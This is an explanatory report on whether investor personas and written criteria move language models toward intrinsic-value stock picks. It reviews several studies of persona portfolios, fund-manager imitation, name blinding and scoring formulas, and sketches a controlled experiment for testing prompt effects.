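The reported figure is a compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the steady yearly rate that would turn the starting value into the final one. It is lower than the average return when returns vary. For example, a gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% averages zero but leaves $99 of every $100. For daily returns, a good approximation is

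ln(1 + CAGR) ≈ mean − variance/2

where the mean and variance are annual figures. The table gives the Buffett agent a mean of 0.2603 and a standard deviation of 0.1860. The right-hand side is therefore 0.2603 − 0.1860²/2 = 0.243. Since e^0.243 is 1.275, the implied return is 27.5% a year, which is below the NASDAQ-100's return.

The same calculation for every row gives:

| Portfolio | Reported return | Implied return | Reported ÷ implied, in logs |
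|---|---|---|---|
| Buffett | 42.2% | 27.5% | 1.45 |
| Piotroski | 30.9% | 20.4% | 1.45 |
| Graham | 28.7% | 19.0% | 1.45 |
| Altman | 25.7% | 17.1% | 1.45 |
| Greenblatt | 19.4% | 13.0% | 1.45 |
| NASDAQ-100 | 29.4% | 29.6% | 0.99 |
| S&P 500 | 26.3% | 26.6% | 0.99 |

The approximation works well for both indexes, but all five agents are off by the same factor. That factor is very close to 365/252, or 1.448, the ratio of calendar days to trading days in a year (about 252). If the calculation counted trading days but treated 365 of them as a year, the portfolios would seem to have grown in less time than they did. Raising 1.275 to the power 365/252 gives 1.422, which matches the reported 42.2%.

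This is an inference from the published table, and the mistake could be elsewhere. If the agents' daily returns included weekends as days with no change, the means would be too low and the 42.2% could be right. The daily returns would settle the question. Kim and colleagues don't appear to have published a correction. If the first explanation is right, all five agents did worse than the NASDAQ-100, and only the Buffett agent beat the S&P 500, by about one percentage point.

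Even if the 42.2% return were correct, it wouldn't show that the persona had moved GPT-4o toward intrinsic value. A portfolio can do well over seven quarters simply because its largest holdings rose.

### Combining several personas

Some researchers have tried to use the differences between personas by having the personas vote. In an early example, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Institutional Portfolio Management*, Abe, Kondo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 ten days of market data, such as interest rates and stock returns, and asked it to predict whether a portfolio of 40% US shares and 60% US bonds would rise by more than 2% over the next five days, fall by more than 2%, or do neither.

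The three personas were an individual who trades over several days and knows little about investing, an institutional investor who thinks in months or years, and an investor with a horizon of 20 to 30 years. Each persona made five predictions for each of 593 weekdays between October 2021 and January 2024.

| Persona | Average accuracy of one prediction | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
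| Short-term | 34.5% | 36.1% |
| Medium-term | 33.3% | 33.9% |
| Long-term | 35.2% | 37.8% |
| All three combined | – | 36.6% |

Always answering "neither" would have been right on 281 of the 593 days, or 47.4% of the time. Abe and colleagues conclude that the predictions beat chance because they compare them with random guessing, which would be right 33.3% of the time. The gaps between personas are about as large as one would expect from luck over this many days. The expert institutional investor scored slightly lower than the novice, so the results don't support the idea that a more knowledgeable persona predicts better.

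Voting helped a little, but most of the benefit came from repeating the same persona. The combined vote was less accurate than the long-term persona's own vote. It detected slightly more of the falls (67%), but did so by predicting 307 falls when only 172 occurred.

The personas did change the explanations. The short-term persona mostly gave reasons to expect a decline, while the long-term one mentioned potential growth more often. But the experiment can't show whether a long horizon moves a model toward intrinsic value, because it gave the personas no information about individual companies and mainly asked for five-day forecasts, even from the 30-year investor.

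### The Livermore fund

Intelligent Alpha tried a similar idea with real money in its Intelligent Livermore ETF, an exchange-traded fund named after the stock trader Jesse Livermore. According to the company's launch letter, the fund grew out of an experiment to see whether ChatGPT could build portfolios that competed with the S&P 500. The experiment developed into an investment committee of three language models.

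When the fund began trading in September 2024, Fortune reported that the committee consisted of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People gave the models financial data and investment philosophies to follow. The strategy also drew on public letters and interviews from Buffett and the hedge fund managers Stanley Druckenmiller and David Tepper. People carried out the trades, but the company's chief executive, Doug Clinton, said the models made the decisions. He also said a model could act as "a super value conscious Buffett acolyte."

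The fund's largest holdings at launch included Meta, NVIDIA and the chipmaker TSMC. Like the Buffett agent's top picks, these are large, much-discussed companies of the kind that models tend to suggest by default. But the fund was designed to hold large companies from around the world, so the models could not choose obscure ones. Its strategy also drew on several investors with different methods, so its holdings are weak evidence of the effect of Buffett's letters. By September 2025 it had 71 holdings and a price-to-earnings ratio of 22.7, according to Stock Analysis' *Intelligent Livermore ETF (LIVR)*.

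An investment of $10,000 at launch had grown to $10,752 by the end of June 2025, according to the annual report published by ETF Architect. The same amount in the S&P 500 would have grown to $11,126. Nine months is too short to judge the strategy, but the result doesn't suggest any special skill.

The fund still exists under another name. TradingView's *Intelligent Alpha Atlas ETF* lists it with its original launch date and the ticker GPT. It remains small, with $22.9 million in assets on 17 July 2026, according to *GPT*, a Pensions & Investments fact sheet that still uses the old name.

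According to ETF Database's *Intelligent Alpha Atlas ETF*, the fund's share selection now begins with an analyst, who sets the structure, concentration limits and a theme inspired by well-known trading strategies. AI then identifies four to six major trading trends and picks companies that fit them. A company can fit a trend at any price, so this method is further from value investing than the use of Buffett's letters might suggest.

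Alpha Architect's *Prospectus* (2024) also covered an Intelligent Omaha ETF, apparently named after Buffett's home city. A fund based on Buffett alone would have matched a value persona more closely, but it would still have needed a comparison fund run by the same models without the persona.

### Copying a real manager's decisions

A better-controlled way to study personas is to check whether they help a model reproduce what a particular investor did. *Fund2Persona* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) built personas from the public filings of 69 actively managed US share funds. It then tested whether Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could predict how each manager would change the fund's ten largest holdings between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

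The test separates the manager's trades from changes in price. Suppose two holdings each make up 5% of a fund, and one rises by 20% while the other stays flat. If the manager doesn't trade, their weights within that combined 10% drift to about 5.5% and 4.5%. If the first holding is still at 5%, the manager must have sold some of it. Park and colleagues scored the model on whether it correctly predicted the manager's decision to increase, maintain or reduce each holding.

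They compared several kinds of persona with a generic model that had the same market information. A separate model also judged which method's commentary came closest to what the manager actually wrote:

| Method | Correct predictions | Commentary judged closest |
|---|---|---|
| No trading at all | 41.6% | – |
| Generic model, no persona | 33.8% | 17.5% |
| Persona from the fund's prospectus | 35.2% | 15.0% |
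| Persona from the prospectus and initial holdings | 36.7% | 20.0% |
| Refined persona from a random other fund | 39.3% | 17.5% |
| Refined persona from the right fund | 44.1% | 30.0% |

The persona based only on a prospectus most resembles an ordinary investment stance, since it describes a philosophy in words. It raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, within the variation between repeated runs, and its commentary was chosen less often than the generic model's.

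Refining the persona helped more, raising accuracy to 44.1%, or 10.3 points above the generic model. The researchers showed another model the earlier trades that the persona had mispredicted, along with the manager's past explanations, and had it rewrite the persona. But using another fund's refined persona still produced more than half of that gain. Much of the improvement therefore came from information about how fund managers behave in general, and the rest from information about the particular manager.

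Always predicting no trade was nearly as accurate as the best persona, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But that method never identifies a purchase or a sale, and it did far worse on a measure that weights each type of decision equally.

Imitating a manager faithfully is also a different goal from estimating intrinsic value. The 69 funds include value funds, growth funds and one that invests by momentum. A model that copied the momentum manager perfectly would move further from intrinsic value.

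A larger benchmark also suggests that describing an investor isn't enough to reproduce the investor's reasoning. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) collected about 201,000 decisions from 151 fund managers and financial commentators. When they gave leading models an investor's profile and current events, the models' reasoning scored only 1.8 out of 5 when compared with the experts' own. Only 16 of the 151 investors were long-term value investors, so the score mostly reflects other styles.

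### A value persona and a neutral analyst read the same filings

*The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a direct test. It compared nine investor personas with a neutral analyst, using 12 open-weight models and 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from companies that had been in the S&P 500. The value persona was a "deep-value investor in the Graham/Buffett tradition" who focused on margin of safety and balance-sheet strength and avoided value traps, shares that look cheap but deserve their low price.

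For each report, a model gave two scores from −1 (bearish) to 1 (bullish). The personalised score could reflect the investor's preferences. The evidence score was supposed to reflect only the report, and the instructions said that the persona must not affect it.

Some personas affected the evidence score anyway. These are the average changes relative to the neutral analyst when every persona read exactly the same passages:

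| Persona | Most negative model | Median model | Most positive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-seller | −0.72 | −0.23 | +0.01 |
| Risk manager | −0.57 | −0.28 | +0.12 |
| Long-only investor | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Value investor | −0.28 | −0.02 | +0.06 |

Nearly every model became more pessimistic when given the persona of a short-seller, who profits when a share falls. The value-investor persona changed the average score by less than 0.1 in 11 of the 12 models. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, which reacted strongly to several personas.

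In one example, a model read eight passages from a 2023 Coca-Cola report. As a short-seller, it emphasised a possible tax bill of $5.6 billion and recommended selling. As a long-only investor, it emphasised the company's strong liquidity and recommended buying.

The value persona has a small average effect, but it may still change individual scores a lot. A value investor should raise some scores and lower others, so large changes could cancel out in the average, whereas a short-seller can be expected to lower most scores. The models were also told to ignore the persona in this score, so the small effect could mean that they complied.

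The prompts contained passages from company reports but no current share price, so a model couldn't work out a margin of safety, whatever persona it had. The value persona could lead the model to give more weight to debt, but not to determine whether a share was cheap.

Asaad and colleagues also checked whether the evidence scores were related to later returns. With the value persona, returns over the following year were 5.6 percentage points higher for the top-scoring fifth of reports than for the bottom-scoring fifth, averaged across the models. This was the largest gap for any of the nine personas. The comparison doesn't include the neutral analyst, so it can't show that the value persona improved the ranking.

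When the study's prompts described the user as the investor and kept the model as a neutral analyst, the effect on the evidence score was usually smaller. It was 51% to 87% smaller, depending on the model, for a user who worried about large losses than for the matching short-seller persona. The descriptions were not identical, which may explain part of the difference, and no user profile matched the value persona. Still, someone who wants advice suited to a value investor without a slanted reading of the accounts could reasonably write "I am a value investor" instead of "You are a value investor".

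### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have given a model the same list of shares with a neutral prompt and a value-investor prompt, then checked which choices were closer to estimated intrinsic value. Asaad and colleagues used a neutral prompt, but their model scored company reports without prices. Kim and colleagues included prices and real choices but no neutral prompt. The pair of NVIDIA memos from *FundaPod* comes close, but it covers one company and combines the persona with a checklist and a calculator.

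The main experiments used shares from large-company indexes or the largest holdings of professional funds, and none compared meme stocks with other shares. They therefore can't show whether a value persona makes a model less likely to recommend a share that is popular on social media.

An investor persona seems likely to have some effect. A model told to act as Benjamin Graham would probably recommend meme stocks less readily than one told to act as a momentum trader.

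But a persona can also make a model favour companies simply because people associate them with that persona, as in the earlier example of Deere. "You are Warren Buffett" may make Apple or Coca-Cola more likely because Berkshire is known for owning them, even when their prices are too high. A value persona could plausibly move a model from popular shares toward intrinsic value, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

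## Do explicit criteria keep a model to the fundamentals?

Explicit criteria specify what a model should measure, which a persona often leaves open. They don't ensure that the model measures it correctly or ignores information about a company from its training. In one study, models with a detailed scoring formula sometimes used the wrong company's accounts or miscalculated averages. In another, about a third of a model's top 20 value stocks changed when the researcher hid the ticker symbols, although some of that change may be due to chance. Computing the formula in code prevents the arithmetic errors but leaves less room for the model's judgement.

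### Why "value investor" is not a complete instruction

This example uses four invented firms. Return on capital is a year's operating profit divided by the money tied up in the business, for example in equipment and warehouse stock.

| Firm | Earnings yield | Return on capital | Rank by yield | Rank by return | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 40% | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 9% | 30% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
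| C | 12% | 6% | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 5% | 12% | 3 | 3 | 6 |

An investor who cares only about the quality of the business picks A, and one who cares only about cheapness picks C. Joel Greenblatt's Magic Formula picks B. As Quant Investing's *MF Rank* explains, the formula adds the two ranks and recommends the companies with the lowest totals. (Greenblatt's version of earnings yield divides operating profit by enterprise value, so it takes debt into account.)

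The label "value investor" could fit at least two of these choices. In *Quality Investing*, Novy-Marx argues that buying excellent companies at ordinary prices is just as much value investing as buying ordinary companies at a discount. But the two approaches select very different shares, because higher-quality firms tend to be more expensive. From 1963 to 2013, the returns of a strategy based on gross profitability had a correlation of −0.58 with those of a strategy based on low prices relative to book value. Investors also disagree on how to measure quality. A strategy based on return on capital had a correlation of −0.27 with one based on the reliability of reported earnings.

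Naming a particular investor can still leave more than one criterion to choose from. Chen and Qu (2026), whose *InvestPhilBench* tests how well models know investors' methods, point out that Graham and Buffett use "margin of safety" differently. In their account, Graham wanted a price below two thirds of net asset value, while Buffett wants a price well below a cautious estimate of intrinsic value. Graham also had other rules. Novy-Marx lists seven criteria from Graham's *The Intelligent Investor*, one of which allows a price of up to one and a half times book value. Net asset value and book value are roughly the same accounting figure, so "choose as Graham would" could mean paying at most 67 cents per dollar of book value, or at most $1.50.

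The result of even a complete formula depends on choices that are easy to overlook, such as the weights and the list of companies. In the example, B wins only if cheapness gets between one third and two thirds of the weight. Now suppose the list also includes two more firms, one with an earnings yield of 11% and a return on capital of 4%, the other with 10% and 5%. Both are worse than C on both measures, but they push B down from second to fourth place by yield. That raises B's total to 6, while C stays at 5 and wins. A prompt that asks for Greenblatt's formula therefore also needs to state which companies to rank.

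### A scoring formula for Spanish shares

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk tested whether a written formula improves a model's stock picks. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score every company in Spain's IBEX 35 index from 0 to 1. The score was meant to show how likely each share was to beat the market over the next month.

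For each model and type of prompt, the researchers built a *long-short portfolio*, which held the five shares with the highest scores and shorted the five with the lowest. Shorting means selling borrowed shares to profit if their price falls. They then compared each portfolio's return with the index's.

They compared three ways of getting the scores. The naïve query left the method to the model, and the structured prompt supplied the six-part formula. The third method, which they call chain-of-thought, started from the structured answers. A person then reviewed each score with the model, step by step, and corrected errors. These are the average monthly returns above the index, with t-statistics in brackets:

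| Model | Naïve | Structured | Step-by-step review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.72% (−0.59) | 1.5% (1.41) | 3.0% (2.02) |
| DeepSeek | 0.69% (0.45) | 2.4% (1.22) | 2.7% (1.68) |
| Gemini | 0.94% (0.62) | 2.8% (2.89) | 3.0% (3.12) |
| Perplexity | 0.50% (0.26) | 2.3% (3.13) | 3.5% (3.01) |
| Average | 0.35% (0.18) | 2.24% (2.16) | 3.04% (2.45) |

A t-statistic is an average divided by its standard error, so a larger one is harder to explain by luck. With only ten months of data, an ordinary test at the 5% level requires a t-statistic of about 2.26. Gemini and Perplexity exceed this with both the structured prompt and the review. ChatGPT and DeepSeek don't reach it with either, although Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk use a more lenient threshold and describe all four reviewed results as significant. The average t-statistics in the last row are only a summary, because averaging four t-statistics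 doesn't produce a valid test.

Across all 35 shares, the improvement was much smaller. The models correctly predicted whether a share would beat the index 55.4% of the time with the naïve query, 57.9% with the structured prompt and 57.1% with the review. The structured prompt therefore gave each model about nine more correct predictions out of 350. Most of the difference in returns came from the ten shares at the top and bottom of each list, where a few lucky picks matter a lot.

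The review's results also include the reviewer's own work. Reviewers were supposed to use only information from before the first trading day, but their reviews sometimes continued after it. Those who had already seen prices move that month might have found it hard to ignore the changes.

### The structured prompt changed more than the criteria

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's results can't isolate the effect of the formula, because the structured prompt differed from the naïve one in several other ways. It gave the date, told the model to use the most recent data, and asked for the source and date of the figures in a sample table. It also promised a $1,000 tip for a better answer and threatened a penalty for a poor one. Any of these could have changed the scores, and the instruction to use recent data seems especially likely to have helped.

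The study also suggests that better information alone might help some models nearly as much as a structured prompt. The researchers gave some of the models official company filings and averaged the resulting score with the original one. For ChatGPT and Perplexity, this raised the average return of the naïve query from about −0.1% a month to 1.8%, close to the 1.9% or so that the structured prompt earned without filings. DeepSeek did worse with the filings because it often failed to read long ones. Ten months of returns are also too noisy to establish how much the information alone matters.

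Fundamentals (valuation, growth and financial health) also made up only 55% of the formula's score. The rest came from recent price movements, the outlook for the economy and industry, and sentiment. The models were predicting one-month returns, whereas a share priced below its intrinsic value can take years to rise. So the study suggests that structure may help with short-term predictions, but it doesn't show that criteria make a model focus more on intrinsic value.

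### How models misapplied the formula

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found errors in the models' work that are at least as informative as the returns. Some were data errors. One model analysed Amadeus IT Group, the Spanish travel-technology firm, using the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire. Others combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price, or gave a closing price that didn't exist.

Models also misinterpreted the measures. They sometimes treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, when the formula was meant to count it as a good one. One model saw a company described as "overvalued" and turned that description into a ratio of 22.

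The models also made arithmetic errors, such as giving a weighted score of 0.71 instead of 0.56. Some category scores were impossible because they fell outside the range of the two measures they averaged. For example, no weighted average of 0.5 and 0.7 can be 0.8. One model skipped the calculation for banks and gave them all 0.85. When asked to correct a mistake, models sometimes acknowledged it and then used the wrong figure again.

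Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk don't report how often each error occurred, but they say errors became less common during the ten months and had not disappeared by January 2026. Newer models probably make fewer. A score calculated to two decimal places looks as if the model followed the formula even when it didn't, so a user has to see the inputs and intermediate steps to check whether it did.

### Hiding the names

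A model can also depart from the criteria without making an obvious error, by letting its opinion of a company influence the ranking. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, proposes a way to detect this, based on the blinding used in medical trials. It has six steps:

1. Find the columns that identify each item, such as company tickers or gene names.
2. Replace each name with a random code, such as Company_042, and use the same code everywhere.
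3. Look for other data that could reveal an identity, and rescale, group or remove them.
4. Shuffle the rows.
5. Send the coded table and the original table to the same model in separate new conversations, and compare the answers.
6. Translate the codes back into names.

Cuccarese developed the method for choosing targets for cancer drugs. In one test, Claude ranked genes in a table by how promising they looked for treating colorectal cancer. It ranked the gene KRAS fifth when the table showed only a code for it, and first when the table showed its name. Claude justified the first-place ranking by citing existing drugs against KRAS. Those drugs weren't in the table, which is good evidence that the model used outside knowledge.

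To see whether the same thing happens with shares, Cuccarese gave Claude valuation, growth, profitability, debt and dividend data on about 500 companies in the S&P 500. The prompt told Claude to identify undervalued companies and rank the 20 most attractive strictly by the data provided. Because size and industry together can reveal the largest companies, Cuccarese adjusted all the figures relative to each company's sector. One version of the table showed tickers and the other showed codes, but they were otherwise identical.

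Cuccarese repeated the comparison with five random seeds. The two top-20 lists shared between 12 and 14 companies, with an average of 13, so hiding the tickers changed seven of the 20 on average. In four of the five comparisons, the health insurers Elevance and Cigna ranked higher when their tickers were visible. The gas producer Coterra ranked lower in three of them.

Two lists of 20 drawn at random from 500 companies would share only 0.8 companies on average, so the data had a large influence on both lists. Cuccarese attributes the seven changes to brand recognition, which is plausible, but there are other explanations.

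### How much of the change came from the names?

Some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs. All five comparisons are between a coded list and a named one, and Cuccarese doesn't report how many companies two coded lists, or two named lists, shared. If two runs of the same prompt also shared only 13 companies, the names would have had no visible effect.

Rankings can look stable overall while the top of the list still changes a lot. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI stock scores, repeated queries gave rankings with a correlation of 0.90. If the scores of 500 companies follow a bell curve, two rankings with that correlation would share only about 13 of their top 20. Cuccarese found the same overlap, so noise alone could plausibly produce a change of that size. The two studies used different prompts and data, however, so this doesn't show that the effect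 was noise.

The repeated movements of particular companies don't rule this out. If names had no effect and a company were equally likely to move up or down each time, it would move up in at least four of five comparisons about 19% of the time, and down in at least three of five half of the time. With dozens of companies near the top, a few would show such patterns by chance. Elevance and Cigna are also not obvious examples of brand recognition, since many S&P 500 companies are far better known. Claude may have known something else about them, such as how investors viewed health insurers.

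The prompt also set no weights. Claude was supposed to use only the data, but it still had to decide how much cheapness mattered compared with profitability. As the four invented firms show, different weights can produce different winners from the same data, so two of Claude's lists could differ even if Claude followed the instruction both times.

Names probably matter most when the data don't clearly favour one option. In Cuccarese's gene study of four cancers, the coded and named lists shared 90% of their genes for leukaemia, where the data pointed to a few strong candidates, but 75% for a brain cancer with weaker signals. Each figure comes from a single comparison. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested a case where the specifications favoured no option. Three models recommended a real skincare brand over nine invented ones with the same specifications in all 670 trials. A shopper might reasonably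 do the same, since an unfamiliar brand may be riskier, but that reason is weaker for S&P 500 companies, which are all real and file audited accounts.

### Models can sometimes recognise a company without its name

Another problem would make the effect of names look smaller than it is. If the model recognises a company from its figures, the coded version isn't really blind, and the two lists will be more alike than they should be. Cuccarese acknowledges this and gives the example of a smartphone company worth $3 trillion, which could only be Apple.

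How often models can identify an anonymised company depends on the data. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) removed names, tickers, people, dates and price movements from news about S&P 500 companies, and asked models to choose the right company from four in the same sector. Three commercial models chose correctly in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. News stories describe products and events, so a company can remain recognisable without its name.

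Companies seem harder to identify from numerical data. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tested whether ten leading models could identify shares from disguised trading data. The best model included the right ticker among its five guesses only 10.2% of the time, slightly above chance. This task was harder than choosing from four companies, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Cuccarese's table of adjusted financial ratios contained no news, which should have made the companies hard to recognize, but the study didn't test whether Claude could identify them.

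The equity experiment also covered only one family of models and hid only tickers. The size of the effect could be quite different for another model, smaller companies, or a prompt with fixed weights. The experiment provides a useful method and a first result, but it does not prove that reputation determines a third of a model's value picks.

### Blinding can remove useful information

A blinded ranking isn't necessarily better, and Cuccarese doesn't claim it is. The study doesn't compare either list with later returns or estimates of intrinsic value. A model might also know something correct and relevant that isn't in the table, such as that a company's low price reflects a lawsuit.

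In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini transcripts of calls between companies and investors, and asked it to estimate the chance of a credit-rating downgrade over the next year. Its estimates predicted downgrades better when it saw the original text than when it saw an anonymised version. The calls and the downgrades all came after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have remembered the outcomes.

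Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an announcement that a company will lay off 10,000 employees. This might be a sign of deepening trouble at a struggling retailer, but sensible cost control at a highly profitable technology firm. Without the name and the number, the two announcements look the same. Wu and colleagues removed many figures as well as names, and keeping either the numbers or the names of companies and people recovered more of the lost accuracy than keeping places or other details. Cuccarese hid only the tickers and kept the adjusted figures, so less information should have been lost.

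The researchers then had the model score ten credit-risk factors from the rating agency S&P Global's published method and support each score with an exact quotation. The combined scores still predicted downgrades less well when the text was anonymised. About 59% of this loss came from cases where the model quoted the same passage but scored its risk differently. Even with written criteria and required quotations, the model's reading therefore still depended on the company's apparent identity, which in this case improved its predictions.

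Comparing the named and blinded lists is more useful to a user than either list alone. If a company ranks much higher with its name visible, the user can ask the model which fact explains the difference and check that fact. If the model's only explanation is that the company is a trusted leader in its industry, the user has good reason to prefer the blinded rank.

### Should the model judge, or only supply the numbers?

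A user can apply explicit criteria in two main ways. The model can read the evidence and score each company itself, or it can collect the inputs while ordinary code calculates the result. With Greenblatt's formula, for example, the model would find each company's operating profit, debt and capital, and a short program would calculate the ratios and rank the companies.

Code applies the rule in the same way every time, and anyone can trace how it reached the result. A model's answers can also be identical every time and still be wrong. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models the same table of genetic results and asked them to select genes by stated rules, ten times for each task. This is how closely their lists matched the correct ones, where 1 means identical and 0 means that they had nothing in common:

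| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select genes that meet a strict threshold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Select genes in a borderline range | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Rank the top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the ranking task, each model gave the same list in all ten runs, including the two whose lists were mostly or completely wrong. When a small change in wording shifted the emphasis between two statistics, Gemini's lists had an overlap of only 0.08. Claude's zeros need some caution because it also listed 20 genes per run that weren't in the table, which suggests it may not have been reading the table properly. The study covers one dataset, but simple code would have done the threshold tasks without error.

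The drawback of code is that it accepts whatever inputs it gets. If a model supplies the accounts of Amadeus Fire for Amadeus IT, the program will score the wrong company. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk recommend requiring a source for every figure and checking it, because models sometimes invent sources too. Code also can't detect a misleading figure. Suppose that firm D from the earlier example sells its headquarters and the gain doubles its operating profit for one year. Its earnings yield rises to 10% and its return on capital to 24%. D overtakes B on yield, and all four firms now tie with a total of 5. A model that reads the notes to the accounts could spot the one-off gain and leave it out.

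Letting the model judge keeps this flexibility, but the model may then treat companies inconsistently. It might excuse a bad year at a famous company as temporary but count the same bad year against an obscure one. Kim and colleagues' investor personas had this weakness because the model applied their formulas without showing its steps. A reader can't easily tell a sensible exception from a biased one unless the model lists its adjustments.

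FutureSearch's valuation tool has AI forecast a company's business without relying on other analysts' forecasts, and leaves the share price until last. A forecast leaves much more room for opinion than a figure from last year's accounts, so the company's reputation could affect it even when the share price can't.

A model can also write the formula itself. In the cancer project, Cuccarese had Claude Sonnet repeatedly improve a scoring program. The model saw only numbered columns, with no gene or disease names. At first, the program ranked the targets of approved drugs above 68% of other genes on average, and by the sixth round it ranked them above 82%. This worked because the approved drugs provided known correct answers. Intrinsic value has no such answers, and a program tuned to past share prices would learn to pick stocks that had risen, which may not have been undervalued.

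For most users, it is reasonable to have code do the arithmetic and the model do the reading. The model can list each adjustment it proposes, such as removing D's one-off gain, as a separate entry with a quotation. The code then calculates the ranking with and without these adjustments, so the user can see how much the model's judgement changed it. Many current assistants can write and run this code if asked.

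### What the criteria leave out

A company can meet every numerical criterion and still be a poor investment, because the usual measures describe the past. Firm B's 30% return on capital is attractive, but high profits draw competitors. At an earnings yield of 9%, a buyer pays about $11 for each dollar of current annual profit. If competition halves the profit, the buyer has paid $22 for each dollar. How likely that is depends on the company's competitive position, including how easily customers could switch to a rival, which neither column of the table measures.

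The quality of management is also hard to capture in a formula. Suppose B has $1 billion of capital and earns $300 million a year. Its managers invest another $100 million in a project that earns only $5 million a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth $50 million, half of what the project cost. But B's return on capital falls only from 30% to 27.7%, and it still ranks second. A habit of bad investments would take years to show up in the formula, though a careful reader of the annual reports might notice it much sooner.

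Accounting rules can distort the inputs even when nobody is trying to mislead. Novy-Marx notes that accountants count research and advertising spending as a cost in the year it occurs, although it may produce profits for years afterwards. Suppose a company with a market capitalisation of $1 billion would earn $100 million before research and spends $40 million on it. Its reported earnings yield is 6%, so it looks expensive next to a company with the same market capitalisation that earns $100 million, a 10% yield, and does no research. The first company could easily be the better purchase if its research is good. If the research only keeps its existing products from falling behind, 6% is the fairer figure.

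More criteria can narrow some of these gaps. For example, one common test of accounting quality compares reported earnings with the cash a company received, since a large difference can be a warning sign. Other gaps need rules that can reject a company outright. Chen and Qu describe Buffett's approach as six steps in a fixed order, each of which can end the analysis. The first is to check whether the investor understands the business. If not, the investor rejects the company however cheap it is, whereas in a weighted score a low price can offset failures on other criteria.

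Models know famous investors' methods less well than their fluent answers suggest. In a preliminary test, Chen and Qu asked four models about these methods without giving them any documents. On questions about the steps of a method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.93 out of 1 on a general grade, but about 0.77 when a grader checked each step separately. On questions about applying a method to a new case, scores on the stricter check were 0.57 to 0.62. If the user writes the steps and the grounds for rejection into the prompt, the model doesn't have to remember them, and the user can check each one.

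## How can the effect of a prompt be measured?

A prompt's effect is the change it makes to a model's answers beyond the differences that would appear anyway. To measure it, an experimenter needs a control prompt, repeated runs, several wordings of each prompt, and outcomes chosen in advance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve a model's performance, and criticised some of them for having no control prompt without a persona.

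The experiment described here combines methods from recent research to test whether a value stance makes a model choose cheaper shares when it is given the same companies and figures. Nobody appears to have run it, so the example results are invented unless they come from a named study.

### The data table and the prompts

Every run uses the same table of 200 US-listed companies, with all figures from one date. The experimenter first picks 20 meme stocks, using the number of forum posts about each company in the previous month. The other 180 are 45 each of four kinds: large and cheap, large and expensive, small and cheap, and small and expensive. "Cheap" here means a high earnings yield. The table gives each company's share price, market capitalisation, profit, debt, five years of sales, and *free cash flow*, the cash a business has left after its costs and investments. It leaves out news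 coverage, so a model that favours much-discussed companies has to rely on what it learned in training.

If the date lies in the past, the table should include companies that have since failed. A company heading for failure can look cheap on last year's profit, so a table that omits such companies would contain too few value traps. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 papers and found that only 1.2% discussed the distortion from leaving out failed companies.

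The task is always to choose the 20 companies most worth buying and to explain each choice in at most 40 words. Each run starts a new conversation, with web search off and the rows in a new random order. Eight prompts add different things to this task:

| Prompt | What it adds | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | – | – |
| Filler | Remarks about the table's layout | Neutral | Effect of any extra text |
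| Irrelevant persona | "You are Alex, and your favourite colour is green." | Filler | Effect of any identity |
| Value stance | "Choose as a value investor would." | Filler | Effect of the value approach |
| Growth stance | "Choose as a growth investor would." | Value stance | Whether the kind of investor matters |
| Named investor | "You are Warren Buffett." | Value stance | What the name changes |
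| Criteria | Written measures, thresholds and weights | Filler | Effect of the rules |
| Persona with criteria | "You are Warren Buffett", plus the same rules | Criteria | What a persona adds to the rules |

The filler has to be as long as the text it is a control for, so it needs a short version for the stances and a long one for the criteria. Even meaningless extra text can affect a model's answers. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) padded test questions with characters such as spaces, quotation marks and blank lines. The most harmful padding lowered accuracy by an average of 21.6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for GPT-5. Filler will probably have little effect on a leading model, but checking takes little effort.

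The growth stance is also needed, to test whether the word "value" has an effect of its own. If the value and growth stances both move a model toward profitable companies, the word "investor" probably caused the change, and "value" added little. The named investor needs a second comparison, with the irrelevant persona, because "You are Warren Buffett" gives the model an identity as well as a famous name.

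An instruction to be objective doesn't belong in the neutral prompt, because it is a treatment that can itself change the model's answers. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) tested three prompts meant to remove a model's lean toward buying or selling. Gemma 4 12B and Mistral 24B barely leaned either way to begin with, and all three prompts pushed them toward buying.

Each prompt also comes in two versions, one with company names and one with codes in their place, which makes 16 combinations. Comparing the two versions helps to show how a persona works. Suppose the Buffett prompt raises the number of Berkshire Hathaway's holdings among the 20 picks from two to six with names, but only from two to three with codes. Then about three of the four extra holdings depend on the model identifying the companies, and the model could have picked the fourth from the figures alone.

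### What to count in the answers

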